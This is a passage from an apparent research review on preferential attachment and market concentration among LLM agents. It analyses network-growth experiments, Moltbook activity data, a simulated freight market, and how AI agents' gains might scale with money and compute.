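For *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) collected more than a million decisions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. Each network started with four linked nodes and grew to 1,500. For each new node, the model received a random selection of 10 or 50 nodes, with a short random name and a link count for each, and had to choose two, three or five to link to.

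For comparison, the researchers grew networks of the same size with fixed rules. In one, newcomers always chose the nodes with the highest counts on their list. In another, they chose from the list in proportion to the counts, and in a third, they chose from the whole network in proportion to degree.

When the prompt contained only names and counts, all four models produced networks close to those of the first rule, with Gemini the closest. The match was clearest with lists of 50, because a list of ten often contains no large hub, so even an agent that always takes the top entries cannot choose one. The comparison uses the shape of the degree distributions and how often large nodes link to small ones, so it does not give the percentage of choices that went to the top entries. Models that usually, but not always, took the top entries would probably produce very similar networks.

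The choosers saw random lists of fixed length, which prevent a lasting hub in a large network whatever the choosers prefer. The results are therefore evidence about the choosers, but not about how concentrated a network of them would become if the options were displayed differently.

The procedure had two flaws. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not reshuffle the names, so some of the concentration could come from popular letter combinations. The models also sometimes returned names that were not on the list, and if asking again did not help, the researchers substituted the most similar name on the list. They argue that name preferences had little effect once the prompt included social information, but this does not cover the networks with counts alone, and the comparison with the highest-count rule depends on those networks.

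### Similarity competes with popularity

In a second set of networks, with 350 nodes and lists of 50, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave every node one social attribute, such as an age group, a gender or a political orientation. Although the counts were still shown, the models no longer simply chose the nodes with the highest ones, and many tended to choose nodes with an attribute like their own.

Politics had the strongest effect, as measured by the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if links form regardless of an attribute and 1 if they join only nodes that share it. For political orientation, the coefficient exceeded 0.95 in some of the networks. With two groups of equal size, this means that at most about one link in 40 joined a liberal to a conservative. A node can hardly become the hub of the whole network under these conditions, however strongly newcomers on its own side prefer nodes with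 many links, because newcomers on the other side almost never choose it.

Some attributes attracted links the way a popular name does. Male newcomers linked to female nodes more often than female newcomers linked to male nodes, and newcomers without a college degree linked to graduates more often than graduates linked to non-graduates. The favoured groups ended up with more links on average. This advantage would have appeared even if link counts had not affected the models' choices, so estimating the kernel without the attributes would wrongly attribute part of it to preferential attachment.

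### Agents that talk before they choose

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and repeated five of them, including the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. One objection was that a list of names and link counts reveals the theory behind the experiment. The researchers gave six leading models the simulations' instructions and asked what each simulation was testing. The models identified the subject in 65.2% of cases.

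This is a serious problem for measuring γ. Preferential attachment is well known, so a model that recognises the experiment may choose popular nodes because it knows the expected answer. The measured kernel would then partly reflect what the model has read about networks, and would poorly predict how it chooses a supplier or a trading partner. Newer models probably recognise experiments more often. In an earlier trial on a smaller set of studies, with models from 2024 and 2025, the figure was 50.8%.

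The researchers therefore redesigned the experiment. They gave each agent a personality and a life story, and removed all link counts from the prompt. A newcomer talked to every existing agent, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and then chose up to three friends. This takes much more computation than reading a list. A network of 300 agents requires 44,850 conversations in addition to the 300 choices, so the researchers stopped at that size and ran the simulation five times.

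The tail exponent was 2.13 in the new design, which hid the counts and added conversations, and 1.90 in a repeat of the original design with 300 agents. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.37 to 0.84). Rewording the original prompt alone raised the exponent from 1.90 to 2.14, about as much as the new design did. A statistical test did not rule out a power law in any of these networks, but the test is weak because the tail contains few nodes with 300 agents.

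Agents can produce hubs without seeing any link counts, but the new design does not show why. Some agents may have personalities that appeal to almost everyone who talks to them, so they would keep gaining links quickly regardless of how many they already had. Under preferential attachment, the existing links would themselves help attract new ones, perhaps because popular agents mention their friends in conversation. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could give some agents extra links at random and see whether later newcomers choose them more often.

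### Prompted roles

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had agents answer questions from incomplete evidence or debate the right answer. The agents could exchange messages. The networks started with four agents, two of each type, and developed over 100 steps. The two types differed in their underlying model, the role assigned by the prompt, or both.

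Links in these networks have weights. When one agent sends a message, the recipient decides how much communication to accept, in the form of text length, further rounds of messages and reasoning effort. In runs that compared models from the same family, the stronger model usually became more influential. For example, GPT-4.1 outranked GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 3.5 Flash outranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

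Roles could reverse this order. When all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, those told to explain answers became more influential than those told to verify them, and agents told to argue for a claim outranked those told to argue against it. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the less influential roles the stronger model, but the weaker agents usually remained at the centre. A line in the prompt outweighed a considerable difference in ability, so the leaders in such a network may not be the best agents.

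Here, "influential" refers only to the ratio of the communication that a type of agent sends to the communication it receives. Agents whose job is to explain things can be expected to send more than they receive. This ratio is not a substitute for degree, because a type could have a high ratio and few links, or many links and a ratio of 1.

The experiment also has part of a linear kernel built in. Agents did not choose whom to consider. A program first picked the type of the candidate, and for an agent on the receiving end, the probability of type R was

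[D(R) + δN(R)] / [D + δN]

D(R) is the total weight of the links that agents of type R have received, N(R) is the number of such agents, D and N are the same totals for both types together, and δ is a positive constant. Summing the kernel k + δ over all agents of type R gives D(R) + δN(R). When δ is small, if one type has received 60% of all communication so far, its agents appear as candidates about 60% of the time. Even agents that accepted every message equally would therefore produce linear preferential attachment between the types.

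Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the result depends on both visibility and the agents' decisions. They justify the sampling rule by the cost of letting every agent see all the others. They also report that their networks differ from random ones, but the sampling rule alone could cause that difference. A better comparison would keep the rule and replace the agents' decisions with random weights.

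Once the program had picked a type, it chose an agent of that type uniformly at random. An agent with many links was no more likely to become a candidate than a newcomer of the same type, so the display had γ = 0 for individuals within a type. The setup tests competition between two groups and cannot show whether a single agent would build a growing lead over the others.

Their mathematical analysis also describes a milder process than a winner-take-all contest. They assume that the shares of the two types always drift towards one stable equilibrium, and prove that the shares then converge to it. In an urn with linear or superlinear feedback, by contrast, early luck has permanent effects. If the assumption holds, the leading type leads because of its model or its role, and would regain the lead after a bad start.

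### Exponents fitted to individual choices

None of the networks described so far has a fitted value of γ. The closest to one comes from another experiment by Papachristou and Yuan, in which models chose friends in real networks: Facebook friendships at three American colleges, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and messages between a company's employees.

The researchers removed one of a person's links and asked a model to choose a new contact for that person. The candidates were the removed contact and several people with no link to the person, 15 in total for the colleges and 5 for the other two networks. The prompt described the candidates and their place in the network. Using the same kind of choice model as Overgoor and colleagues, Papachristou and Yuan then estimated how much the models cared about degree, about shared attributes and about common neighbours. The coefficient for degree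 plays the part of γ:

| Network | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Swarthmore | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Chicago | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Andorra | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Company | 1.06 | 1.38 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.04 |

All the college values are below 0.5. Only three values in the table are above 1, all from the company, where the models tended to link ordinary employees to managers. Papachristou and Yuan compare this to people looking for better career prospects.

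The coefficients may differ somewhat from γ because the researchers rescaled the degrees before taking logarithms. GPT-4o Mini's results for Swarthmore and Chicago are identical, even to the second decimal of a statistic that should depend on the sample, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

The estimates also depend on which other variables the equation includes. For GPT-4 at Caltech, the coefficient is 0.50 with degree alone, about zero after adding common neighbours, and 0.41 with both common neighbours and shared attributes. As with the followers on Flickr, the estimate from degree alone is more relevant for predicting whether the best-connected nodes extend their lead, and 0.50 is clearly sublinear.

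Temperature made little difference here. GPT-4's coefficient at Caltech was 0.41 at T = 0.5 and 0.36 at both T = 1 and T = 1.5. Under the formula γ/T, it would have fallen by two thirds between T = 0.5 and T = 1.5. GPT-4 was probably nearly certain of its answer for each list, so its choices varied because the candidates did, and a higher temperature could not change them much.

A model's γ seems to depend on the prompt, since these low exponents are otherwise hard to reconcile with the star-like networks. When GPT-4o Mini saw only names and counts, it almost always chose the highest count, and no finite γ describes an agent that always does so. When it saw fuller profiles of students at Caltech, its exponent was 0.34. Agents that choose between real products or partners usually see a price, a description or a record of past work, so the result with profiles is probably the better guide to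 their behaviour. The same agents could still come closer to always choosing the most popular option on a platform that shows little apart from popularity.

The grown networks are small, which limits what can be learned from them. The largest had 2,500 nodes, and several had 350 or fewer. Even with 1,000 nodes, the best connected node has only about ten more links at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.9, a difference that chance can easily hide. Most of the models are also old. Apart from Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, the models named for these networks date from 2025 or earlier. The newer models in Papachristou and Yuan's comparison had the stronger preference for hubs.

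In most of these experiments, the nodes that received links did nothing to attract them. The language models chose which nodes to link to and faced no penalty for choosing badly. Only Zhang and Krishnamurthy had agents write messages to persuade others to connect, and those agents could not use the links they gained to buy more visibility. An agent that invests its gains in advertising, lower prices or more computing time could face a steeper attachment kernel than any of these choosers would produce on their own.

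## 2025–2026: concentration among AI agents on a platform and in markets

Outside the laboratory, AI agents compete for attention on Moltbook, a social site that opened in January 2026. As people do on Reddit, the agents write posts, comment, vote posts up or down, and join topic-based communities. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents from Moltbook's first eight months.

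### Unequal attention on Moltbook

In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped who had replied to whom by 2 February, about a week after Moltbook opened. The top tenth of the 17,417 agents they mapped received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

The inequality in replies on Moltbook is compatible with a weak preference for agents that already have many. On average, about nine other agents had replied to each agent. In a growing network where each newcomer makes nine links with no preference (γ = 0), the top tenth of nodes would receive about 34% of incoming links, because older nodes have had more time to collect them. With Barabási and Albert's linear kernel, they would receive about 55%. Moltbook's share lies between the two. The comparison is rough, because agents on Moltbook keep making links long after they arrive,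 and because a linear kernel with a smaller head start for newcomers would give the top tenth more.

Upvotes were much more unequal than replies. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,083 accounts over twelve days. The median account received 9 upvotes, while the top 1% received 97% of the total. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all accounts have the same amount and close to 1 if one account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts written. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the coefficient for upvotes is still 0.837.

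The first quarter of accounts to post received 1,692 upvotes on average and the last quarter received 1.9, a ratio of 884. The ratio of the medians was 21. If total upvotes had grown in proportion to the number of accounts and each upvote had gone to a random existing account, the first quarter would still have averaged about 17 times as many as the last. Under the simplest linear kernel, the ratio would be about 42. Little or no preferential attachment is therefore needed to explain the ratio of the medians, but the averages depend on a few huge accounts that even a linear kernel would not produce.

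Price and colleagues say the gap could also have arisen because early accounts had more skilled operators, faced less competition, or received promotion from the site during its launch. They call the pattern only "consistent with" preferential attachment.

In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents preferentially attach to others with a good record. They base this on data from 3,050 posts, in which they found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's followers and its karma, a score that adds up the approval it has received. But an agent that arrived early or writes better posts would have more karma and more followers even if nobody looked at either number.

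### Leaders that changed from day to day

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate network of comments and replies for each day. They ranked agents with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents who receive a lot of it themselves. The top ten agents' share of the total PageRank score dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low. Only a handful of agents stood out on any given day, and they were not the same agents each day.

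Under a linear or superlinear kernel, one agent should eventually take the lead and keep it. The turnover on Moltbook is therefore evidence against a strong, lasting advantage for individual agents. But the data cover only the site's first weeks, when many agents were still arriving.

High inequality and rapid turnover can coexist on Moltbook because attention goes to posts, which age quickly. In the eight-month data of De Marzo and colleagues, a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. The average post reaches 99.4% of its three-day upvote total by the end of its first day. A post can collect thousands of comments and still give its author no advantage a week later, unless other agents remember the author. Ageing also limits the attention most scientific papers receive, but over years instead of hours.

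An agent's reputation may help its new posts attract upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that posts by agents with more karma tended to receive more upvotes, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Part of this correlation is automatic, because upvotes on a post add to its author's karma. Measuring the effect of reputation would require comparing each post's upvotes with the karma its author had before publishing it.

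### Humans, default communities and spam

Moltbook does not cleanly show how AI agents behave without human interference. An investigation by the security firm Wiz, which De Marzo and colleagues cite, found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Only about 12% of the accounts ever posted or commented. The site could not check whether an account was an autonomous agent, and a person with dozens of accounts could easily use them to promote one another. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a mixture of humans and AI because people write the agents' prompts and goals.

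According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a typical agent downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it step by step. When the site redesigned this list in early March, daily posts halved. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became an explicit step on the list. A kernel measured on Moltbook would therefore partly reflect the instructions in force at the time.

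A default setting can make the distribution of posts among communities look like condensation, the outcome of a superlinear kernel. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that one community, "general", received 70.2% of the posts they analysed from the first week or so, while more than 2,000 others shared the rest. Every new agent automatically joins five communities, including "general", so it would have been enormous even if no agent cared about a community's size. De Marzo and colleagues exclude these five from their study of the distribution of community sizes.

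Spam distorts the counts even more. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These posts are 0.8% of the total but hold about 10 million comments, roughly half of those collected. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that, in data from the first three and a half days, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. If every comment is counted as a sign of interest, some posts will look like hubs because of a few spammers.

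### An exponent that is not γ

De Marzo and colleagues found that the average number of upvotes on a Moltbook post rises as the number of its comments to the power 0.79, which looks like a sublinear kernel. Posts with twice as many comments have about 1.7 times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit they have about twice as many. The result held when they compared posts of the same age and when they grouped authors by reputation, but they could not find the cause.

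This exponent relates two totals for the same post. A kernel exponent relates what a post has now to what it gains next, and 0.79 is compatible with almost any value of γ. Suppose that a post's upvotes grow at a continuous rate of 7.9% an hour and its comments at 10% an hour. Each count grows in proportion to itself, so both follow an exactly linear kernel. After t hours the post has e^(0.079t) upvotes and e^(0.1t) comments, if it started with one of each, so

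upvotes = comments^0.79

The same exponent could also appear at γ = 0, where agents ignore the counts, if some posts reached more readers and larger audiences commented more readily than they voted. None of these Moltbook studies estimated the attachment kernel.

### A kernel measured on a wiki

The closest thing to a measured kernel for AI agents outside a laboratory comes from a small public wiki where agents left notes for one another in June 2026. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied 1,201 usernames, most of them active for only a few hours. The wiki had no index. An agent looking for a page to write on could start a new one, guess a name, or look at the list of recent edits.

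The researchers examined every case in which an agent added to an existing page for the first time, treating the pages in the last 100 edits as the candidates. The chance that an agent picked a page was close to that page's share of those edits. The fitted line had a slope of 0.87 on linear, not logarithmic, axes, so the slope is not γ either, but the near-proportionality does mean that the kernel is roughly linear for recent edits.

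Pages with many recent edits were usually also popular in the past, so the researchers measured the two effects separately. Among pages with a similar number of past authors, a page with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.9. Among pages with a similar number of recent edits, the chance of being chosen rose about 2.3-fold once a page had a few past authors, then stayed flat up to 50, so γ for past popularity was about zero apart from the initial rise. The wiki's logs do not record what the agents read, so the result describes what they could see.

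The difference in memory matters greatly in the long run. In the model that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to the wiki, an agent starts a new page with probability 0.26. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page that was edited. In the model, 0.5% of pages attract at least 40 agents, close to the 0.7% on the real wiki.

If every edit followed this rule, each one would stay on the list for the next 100 edits. Each of those would have a 0.74/100 chance of copying it, so an edit would lead to an average of 0.74 further edits on the same page. Because this is less than one, activity on every page would eventually die out, and a page that had dropped off the list couldn't return. If the list were unlimited, the rule would be Simon's model, in which an old page keeps gaining edits forever and its share falls only as t^(−0.26). A nearly linear kernel can therefore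 create large temporary hubs without giving any of them a lasting lead.

### One carrier on the first day

Markets differ from social sites because a popular seller can run out of stock or raise its prices. Ezaki and colleagues simulated a freight market in which fifty shippers choose among twenty trucking companies every day for thirty days. Each shipper is a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model receives a prompt listing the trucking companies' prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialities, then names its first, second and third choices. The load goes to the highest-ranked choice that still has space.

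On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 shippers (76%) ranked the same carrier first. None had any experience of the carriers or knew what the others had chosen. If they had picked at random, each carrier would have received 2.5 first choices on average.

Preferential attachment within the simulation can't explain this, because nothing had happened in it yet. The researchers gave some carriers an invented history of up to 180 reviews, which might have helped the favourite, but the same carrier also came first when the prompts showed true reliability instead of customer ratings. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, and models from all three companies chose it more often than any other. With different sets of carriers, the favourite changed and drew between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices.

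The agents therefore concentrated on one carrier because they had the same preferences. Fifty copies of a model given similar prompts are closer to one buyer with fifty orders than to fifty independent buyers. The simulation probably exaggerates this, since all the shippers used the same prompt template and differed only in their stated priority, such as cost or reliability. Real companies would write their own prompts and have their own contracts.

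### Capacity, prices and ratings

Concentration fell after the first day. In one run, the most popular carrier's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across the runs with GPT, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, their share was 42% on a running count that gives recent days more weight. Random choice would give 18%.

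The carriers' limited capacity did the most to limit concentration. An average load weighs 16 tons and a carrier can move between 27 and 70 tons a day, so even a large carrier handles only about four average loads a day. If 37 shippers want the same carrier, it has to turn most of them away, and their loads go to other carriers. The favourite's daily gains are therefore capped, however popular it becomes. Carriers in the simulation could not use their earnings to buy more trucks, as a real company or an agent that reinvests its gains might.

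Prices pushed in the same direction. Each day, a carrier's price changes by 10% of the gap between demand and capacity, measured as a share of capacity. If a carrier has room for 50 tons and requests for 150, the gap is 100 tons, or 200% of capacity, so its price rises by 20%. In the run described above, the favourite reached the maximum price within 13 days, and shippers who cared about cost moved to cheaper carriers, including some with no reviews.

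Ezaki and colleagues tested how much prices mattered by slowing the rate at which they changed. On the second day, the favourite received 23% of first choices at the normal rate, 30% at half that rate and 41% at a fifth of it. By day 30, its share was between 15% and 17% in all three cases. Prices affected how fast concentration fell, but rejections were enough to spread demand eventually.

Ratings could have worked against this by helping the leader, because only carriers that deliver loads collect new reviews. But reviews in this market are unbiased, so more of them make a rating more accurate without raising it on average. They can even help newcomers. One very reliable carrier started with a misleadingly low rating of 0.25 from four reviews, delivered 81 loads during the month, and ended at 0.84.

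The experiments showed no sign that ratings entrenched the leading carriers. The top three carriers ended with 46% of first choices when ratings were live and 43% when the researchers froze them at their starting values, a difference well within chance. With ten runs per condition, the experiments could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. In another test, the prompt showed a popularity score for each carrier, calculated from its recent transactions. If the models strongly preferred whatever others had chosen, the score should have raised concentration, but it made no detectable difference in five runs.

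Ezaki and colleagues also replaced the language models with a simple rule that picked carriers in proportion to one plus their past matches, with older matches counting for less. Over thirty days, this roughly linear rule gave results close to those of random choice. Linear feedback from an equal start evidently works too slowly to produce the concentration seen with language models, at least in a market this small.

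One change to the prompt, showing shippers how much space each carrier had left that day, clearly spread demand. The final share of the top three carriers fell from 46% to 29%. Shippers' preferences had not changed, but they could now see when their favourite was full. They also gained about twice as much from the market, because fewer loads went undelivered.

### Longer lists of carriers

In some runs, each shipper saw only a random selection of the twenty carriers. A short list limits the favourite because many shippers don't see it. This table gives the final share of the top three carriers for different models, where the study reports it:

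| Carriers on the list | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 26% to 31% | Similar shape to GPT | 25% to 31% |
| 15 | 40% | Similar shape to GPT | 25% to 31% |
| 20 | 43% | 51% | 25% to 31% |

The rise for GPT came from the first day's favourite appearing on more lists, not from a stronger attraction to it. The favourite appeared on 15% of the three-carrier lists and on all of the twenty-carrier lists. When it was listed, shippers picked it 57% of the time over the month from three carriers and 14% of the time from twenty. Multiplying these rates gives it about 9% of first choices with three carriers and 14% with twenty.

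Claude's shippers saw the same lists but did not concentrate more as the lists got longer. Since Claude had the same favourite on the first day, the difference must lie in how its choices changed as prices and ratings changed, but the study does not establish how they changed. It also does not show whether the limit of about ten carriers is a fixed number or half of the market. If it is half of the market, a list of ten would restrain a leader much more among a thousand carriers than among twenty.

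### Jobs, expert services and shopping

Other simulated markets have also produced dominant sellers. In *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (December 2025), Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar had language-model agents compete for jobs, build reputations and develop skills. They found that such a market can quickly become a monopoly. An agent that has won more jobs may win the next one because of its reputation or because it has become better at the work. Both favour the agent that is ahead, but only reputation depends on what employers can see of its past success.

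*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, March 2026) simulates markets for expert services, where, as with car repairs, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Most of the trade went to one seller. This alone is weak evidence about γ, because buyers that run on the same model and compare the same prices can all choose the same seller in the first round.

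Shopping experiments measure the response to past success more directly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues let AI agents shop in a mock online store and randomly changed the products' prices, positions and ratings. The agents responded to the number of ratings as well as to the average score. Because the researchers set these numbers themselves, differences in quality can't explain the response, though they could on Moltbook.

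The number of ratings is a rough record of past sales, so the agents' response to it is one half of a preferential attachment loop. If an agent's chance of buying a product with k ratings is proportional to k^γ, and ratings grow in proportion to sales, the market has the kernel k^γ. The experiments did not include the other half, in which purchases add ratings that later shoppers see. They are also weak evidence about products with a million ratings unless the agents have seen products on that scale, because a response measured between 10 and 1,000 ratings may flatten at higher counts.

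### Shared taste or accumulated advantage

Market shares at a single date can't separate a seller that everybody likes from a seller that keeps winning because it has already won. If every buyer independently chooses a seller with probability 76%, its share will be close to 76% from the first day onwards, without any feedback. An urn with linear feedback can also settle at 76%, by luck. The two explanations differ in what they predict if somebody intervenes or runs the market again:

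| Observation | Shared taste | Accumulated advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has sold anything | Demand is already concentrated | Identical sellers have equal chances |
| Same market run again from the start | Usually the same winner | Often a different winner |
| One seller gets extra sales at random | No effect on later buyers | More sales later |
| All buyers switch to a different model | The winner may change at once | The old leader keeps an advantage |

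The freight market fits the shared-taste column on the first day. Demand was already concentrated, and when the set of carriers stayed the same, every vendor's model favoured the same carrier. Assigning the fifty shippers to a mixture of the three vendors' models barely reduced concentration, and the small difference could have been chance. Switching vendors may therefore not dislodge a favourite if the new model has the same preferences.

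Shippers' priorities continued to affect their choice of carrier after the first day. In one run, shippers told to minimise cost ended the month with carriers charging 0.50 per unit on average, while those told to put reliability first paid 1.48. Each group had its own favourite carriers, so the remaining concentration came partly from the groups' different priorities. In another run, one carrier kept between 58% and 68% of first choices among shippers that prioritised reliability, capacity or speciality, but none among those that prioritised cost.

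Ezaki and colleagues could not rule out some accumulated advantage over the rest of the month. When they compared ten markets under three kinds of rating, 76% of the variation in final concentration came from differences between the markets, and the other 24% came from the ratings and chance events. They did not run the same market many times under the same conditions, so they could not isolate the effect of early luck.

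Shared taste also makes the kernel more important, because it can give one seller a large early lead. Suppose that 38 of the first 50 buyers choose one of twenty similar sellers because their models share a preference for it. Independent buyers would rarely create such a lead by luck, but fifty copies of the same model can do it in a day. If all later buyers choose only by past sales, the leader's share would slowly fall towards 5% with γ = 0.5, stay at 76% on average with γ = 1, and almost certainly grow into a monopoly with γ = 2.

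## 2025–2026: how an AI agent's gains depend on what it already holds

An AI agent that wins customers also gets their money, which it can spend on advertising, computing time or more copies of itself. The carriers in the simulated freight market could not do this. Whether a rich agent then outgrows a poor one depends on whether the return per unit held falls, stays level or rises with size, and that differs between money, compute, customers and permissions.

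### A 10% head start

Suppose that two agents hold 1.1 and 1.0 units of a resource and that each grows at the rate

dk/dt = k^γ

The agents do not compete, and luck plays no part. If an agent starts with k₀ units, its holdings at time t follow from

k^(1−γ) = k₀^(1−γ) + (1 − γ)t

for any γ except 1, where the solution is k = k₀e^t. Dividing the first agent's holdings by the second's gives these ratios:

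| Time | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 209 |

With γ = 0.5, the ratio approaches 1, although the gap in units keeps growing, from 0.1 at the start to about 0.6 at t = 10. With γ = 1.5, the agents hold 350 and 100 units at t = 1.8. The first agent's holdings become infinite at t ≈ 1.91 and the second's at t = 2. Real resources run out before that, so the equation can describe only part of an agent's growth.

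Both agents follow the same curve, and the smaller one is always a little under 0.1 units of time behind, the time it takes to grow from 1.0 to 1.1. This delay is nearly the same for all three exponents, but it matters more at γ = 1.5 because the leader grows so much in that time.

A better agent can increase its lead over others even at γ = 1. If two agents start with equal resources and one grows at the rate 1.1k while the other grows at the rate k, the first has 2.7 times as much at t = 10 and about 22,000 times as much at t = 100. Some predictions that one AI company or country will take over rely on this kind of difference in growth rates and do not need γ to be above 1.

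### Money

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and runs one simulated vending machine for a year. The best model on the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515, 31 times its starting money, but still had only one machine. Sales depend on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, so once the agent can afford to keep the machine full, having more money doesn't increase its sales. Under these rules, γ should be close to 0 for most of the year.

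An agent could avoid this limit by investing in the wider economy. If everyone earns the same market rate, γ is 1. In the simulated economy of *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025), the shape of the wealth distribution stays the same when everyone receives new wealth in proportion to what they already have.

The market rate may fall as capital accumulates. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a worker with two hands, who gains little from a third hammer. As long as production needs human labour, more capital lowers interest rates and raises wages. But a lower rate for everybody does not mean that γ is below 1, because if the rate drops from 8% to 4% for large and small investors alike, the ratio between their holdings stays the same.

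Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to replace labour eventually, after which the returns to capital would no longer fall as capital accumulates. Income inequality would then settle at some level if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and interest rate and there were no shocks to anyone's wealth. That level could still be a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

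Trammell and Patel don't expect all investors to earn the same interest rate, however. Some investments have fixed costs, such as the work of judging a young company's technology, that only large investors find worth paying. They cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Small investors also have little access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This suggests a γ above 1 for invested money. They concede that AI could narrow the gap by making private companies easier to value or by pooling small savings.

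In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions two of their claims: that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. He found it hard to separate the parts of the argument, including how fast equipment wears out and why investment returns differ. These two interact. Suppose that a small investor's robots earn 10% of their price each year and a large investor's earn 12%, while both lose 8% to wear. The small investor keeps 2% and the large one keeps 4%. If the large investor's fortune is 1,000 times the small investor's, γ is 1.03 before wear and 1.10 after it.

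AI agents also have to pay for the compute they run on. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, they used about $2,800 worth of model calls, or $400 each. To cover $400 in three days, an agent would have to earn 133% if it started with $300, but only 0.13% if it started with $300,000. If managing the larger sum takes no more compute, γ is well above 1 among small agents and close to 1 among large ones, as with the fixed costs in proof of stake.

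### Compute

Twice the compute can run twice as many copies of a model. If there is enough separate work for all of them and the price of that work doesn't fall, they earn twice as much, and γ is 1. Using the extra compute to train a better model usually gives a smaller improvement, because a language model's prediction error falls only as a small power of training compute. If that power is 0.05, doubling the compute reduces the error by about 3.4%. The effect on income is less clear, because a slightly better trading model might win most of the profitable trades, while a chatbot's customers might not notice a slight improvement.

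Human companies often become harder to manage as they grow. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI companies would avoid this because an agent can always copy itself. It argues that the agent that compounds fastest would then buy or outspend the others until one conglomerate owns nearly everything. Copying removes a reason for γ to be below 1, but it does not give a large company a higher percentage return than a small one.

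The post also assumes that everyone has the same powerful AI, so one agent would need some other advantage to keep compounding faster than the rest. Its best candidate is that some industries, such as advanced chip making, need so much capital that newcomers can't enter. Returns would then rise with an agent's size, at least until it could afford a chip factory.

AI research could give a steeper exponent. Suppose that an AI system improves its own software, and that research speeds up in proportion to the software's efficiency. Later improvements are usually harder to find, so γ depends on how quickly the difficulty rises:

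| Research needed for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 1.5 times as long | 0.42 |
| 2 times as much | Equally long | 1 |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.75 times as long | 1.42 |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In the first row, research slows down even though AI does all of it. So the argument that AI speeds up AI research does not show that γ is above 1.

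An earlier Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, considers the same issue for the whole economy. It finds that sufficiently rapid automation could produce increasing returns to capital and technology, and that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Its arguments against explosive growth include evidence that research has diminishing returns and the possibility that a few tasks are hard to automate. If a tenth of all research time goes to tasks that AI can't speed up, research can never become more than ten times as fast.

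### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asked what such growth would do to the balance between countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a future in which AI can do both mental and physical work. Countries could then turn output into more labour, which produces more output. In Davidson's example, a country's output follows

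Y = Y₀/(1 − cY₀t)

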